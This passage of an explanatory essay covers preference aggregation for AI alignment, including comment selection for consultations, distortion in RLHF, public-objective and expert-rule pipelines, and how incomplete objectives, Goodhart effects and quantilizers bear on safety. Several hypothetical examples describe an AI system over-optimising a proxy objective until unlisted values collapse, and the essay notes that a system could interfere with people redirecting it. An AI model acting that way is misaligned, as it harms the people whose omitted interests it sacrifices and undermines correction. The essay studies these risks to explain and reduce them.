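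Choosing questions in response to earlier votes is far more efficient. In the method Halpern and colleagues propose, each new participant votes on the current shortlist and some other comments, and the organisers swap a comment into the shortlist when it would improve representation. The number of participants needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of comments. Their guarantee still requires too many participants for practical use. With 197 comments, a shortlist of five, 20 votes per person and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 4.3 billion participants.

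Real consultations appear to need far fewer votes. Halpern and colleagues tested a refined version of the method on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 voters, each of whom voted on 20 comments. In 83% of cases, it met a condition that guarantees fair representation. Choosing the most popular comments met the condition in only 62%, even with access to every vote. The tests used a statistical model to fill in missing votes, so the results partly depend on its predictions. The guarantee also assumes that participants arrive at random and that nobody adds comments late.

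Organisers still have to choose what counts as fair. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, point out that two very popular opinions may satisfy justified representation on a list of seven, leaving the other five places unconstrained. They compared several selection rules on data from Remesh, and none was best on every democratic criterion.

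### Votes that hide strength of preference

Suppose 51 people value plan A at 0.6 and plan B at 0.5, while 49 people value A at 0 and B at 1. Plan A wins the vote, but its average value is 0.31, compared with 0.75 for B. The best available average is 2.4 times the winner's average. The distortion of a voting method is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied this idea to AI systems that learn from people's comparisons. They assumed that people value each option between 0 and 1 and choose somewhat at random, but more reliably when the difference in value is larger. The number β measures this reliability. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

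| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The loss is greatest when people choose most reliably. People make fewer mistakes when they care more, so their mistakes are evidence of how strongly they care, and that evidence is missing if they never make mistakes. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help, because the bound holds even with unlimited data.

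Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots on comparisons, fits a single set of scores as if one person had cast all the votes. Gölz and colleagues showed that this method's distortion is at least about β, and can grow exponentially with β when training keeps the model close to its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion by choosing a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in a head-to-head vote.

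These figures are worst cases, and the loss in a real population could be much smaller. But they show that an observer could know exactly what share of people prefers each option to every other and still choose badly.

### Asking the public about ends and experts about means

Bashir voted against the library law because of a mistaken belief, not because he disliked evening opening. *Chain of Alignment*, by Konya and colleagues, describes a similar problem. Someone judging a chatbot's replies to a user in a health crisis wants the user to survive, but picks the wrong reply for lack of medical knowledge.

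They therefore asked the public for objectives and asked experts for rules to achieve them. The test covered three kinds of conversation about mental health, from general questions to emergencies:

1. About 300 members of the US public discussed what they wanted from the chatbot. GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements that had support across different groups.
2. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts in a two-hour workshop.
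3. About 300 members of the public voted on the revised objectives. The researchers kept those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group they compared.
4. The experts developed 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.

A language model then scored 65 chatbot replies by how well they followed the rules. The scores correlated closely with experts' judgments of how well the replies served the objectives (r = 0.841). When one reply served the objectives and another worked against them, the first scored higher about 96% of the time.

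The near-unanimous support for the objectives, reported earlier, held across groups and was between 92% and 96% even in the least supportive one. An earlier process that asked the public about a policy for the chatbot's behaviour had reached 76%. Konya and colleagues suspect that objectives did better because people can share an aim while disagreeing about how to achieve it. That is plausible, but the processes also differed in other ways, and the researchers had discarded objectives with weaker support.

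Broad objectives also leave hard choices to the experts. Nearly everyone may want a chatbot to respect users' privacy and keep them safe, but the rules have to specify what happens when these aims conflict. The study compared the scores with expert opinion, so it did not test whether following the rules helped anyone.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives another reason to keep ends and means apart. It shows that an AI system can go badly wrong if its objective even slightly rewards a means to the goal. Suppose a town wants frequent buses only because they help people get to work. A system rewarded for running buses might keep running them empty.

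### When the record leaves something out

In the earlier example, the town could choose between two car bans using only the column about cars, because the plans were otherwise the same. A powerful AI system might consider millions of plans that differ in every respect, so the columns that nobody filled in would matter a great deal.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a system pursues only some of the things people value. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, but their squares can add up to at most 100, so improving one eventually means giving up some of another.

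Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each, while diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. The designers tell the system to increase only the first two. The total first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

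Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, pursuing any fixed and incomplete objective for long enough makes people worse off by as large an amount as you like. The first is that a world pushed too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, in many cases where each further gain is worth less and requires giving up more. The second is that something the objective omits can fall far enough, so the conclusion doesn't follow if people would hardly suffer from losing what was left out.

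Including everything people value may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant system whose objective includes both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served. If the objective gives too much weight to meals, the system could sacrifice satisfaction completely.

A record that is accurate on average can still be dangerous. Suppose a railway junction has four possible settings, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. A system that values the first three correctly but gives the crash a value of 1 will choose the crash. With more settings, the system could value nearly all of them correctly and still choose the crash. Testing a random sample of entries in the Will matrix would probably miss such an error, but a system searching for the highest score would find it.

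Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such errors are possible, not that they are likely. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as very large errors become more common relative to real differences in value, optimising an estimate goes from helpful to useless and then to harmful. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger optimisation first improved and then reduced a model's performance by the intended standard.

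A guarantee that covers every option gives much better protection than high average accuracy. If every option's estimated score is within 0.1 of its true score, the option with the highest estimate is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. The 41 hours of answers give such a guarantee for every item on the list. But a future's score is the sum of many items, so small errors can add up, and a system may find futures with features that aren't on the list.

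*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information a designer would have to communicate to make a fixed objective safe for a highly capable system. The lower bound rises as each particular outcome becomes less likely to be achievable, because the designer then has to identify more safe alternatives. Suppose the threshold for safety is a value of 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary objective would yield a value of about 0.01, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable. The bound is then about 2.3 billion bits, roughly a tenth of what one person's behaviour could convey in 80 years. For an AI system that writes software, Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes, which nobody could supply.

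The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The same assumption made Bashir's unanswered questions impossible to predict, and it is just as doubtful here. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes with equal value and argue that the requirement could remain just as large, but they leave more realistic connections between outcomes to future work.

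### Acting on partial knowledge

One reply is to limit how much a system may change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if everything the objective omits stays as it was, any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. But somebody has to know what to protect, and the rule can also prevent useful changes. On the recommendation website, keeping diversity and well-being at 6.4 would leave no room to improve the other two, so the total would stay at 18.8.

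A system can also avoid fully maximizing its objective. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-looking options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose a faulty record ranks a disastrous plan first out of 1,000. A system that always takes the top plan will choose the disaster, while one that picks at random from the top 100 will choose it 1% of the time. But when the record is right, the random choice will usually miss the best plan.

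Marklund and colleagues proved a more hopeful result about limited optimisation. However little a designer communicates, a system can improve on the starting point by pursuing some objective weakly enough. This requires only that some options that look equally good beforehand can turn out better than others. A little knowledge can therefore justify a small change even when relying on it for a large change would be dangerous.

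Organisers also need to know less if they can reverse a decision. The town could ban cars for a month and then ask people again, so a mistake would last only a month. It can't undo demolishing the market hall, so it should demand much stronger evidence before doing that. But being able to stop a system is not enough by itself. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system that can destroy one thing people value for a tiny gain in another could do great harm before anyone reacts, so the only completely safe policy is to switch it off immediately, which achieves nothing.

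Continuing to ask people what they want works better if the system doesn't waste resources in this way and changes the world slowly enough for them to respond. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can then reach the best possible outcome by repeatedly updating an objective that includes only two things at a time, as long as the system leaves everything else unchanged during each step.

On the recommendation website, the designers could first ask the system to balance revenue against diversity. The best balance is 5 each, which raises the total from 18.8 to 19.4. They could then do the same with engagement quality and well-being, which would bring the total to the maximum of 20. At each step they need to know only which two things are most worth trading against each other. But the proof assumes that what people want stays the same, that they can identify the right trade at each step,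 and that each further gain is worth no more than the last. The system must also not interfere with their attempts to redirect it.

Asking regularly need not take much of anyone's time. To estimate worldwide support for 1,000 items to within 3 points every month, organisers would need about 5.9 million answers a month. Spread over 8 billion people, that is one question per person every 113 years. Organisers would need many more answers to produce separate estimates for many small groups, which they would have to do to notice harm to people such as the town's wheelchair users.

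Some decisions need no collective record. If Alice decides how to treat her own back pain, nobody else has to know her entry for it. Leaving such decisions to the people concerned removes many of the private wants that made the matrix so hard to complete. Similarly, Konya and colleagues say that local government should probably follow the will of the people it affects rather than that of all humanity.

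Treating people differently can also achieve more than any single decision for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe two equally large groups and two chatbot answers, where each group values only the answer the other doesn't. Any single policy for everyone gives an average value of at most 0.5, but giving each group the answer it prefers gives 1. They also used people's ratings of four coffees to test a method that learns what to offer different groups. For the group each method served worst, that group's best single choice was 1.08 times as good as this method's result and 1.28 times as good as the result of a method that treated everyone alike.

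The footbridge, by contrast, can't be both open and closed at midnight, so the nurse's decision to walk home that way affects the neighbours who want quiet, and their decision to close it affects her. The town has to choose, and it needs to hear from her first.
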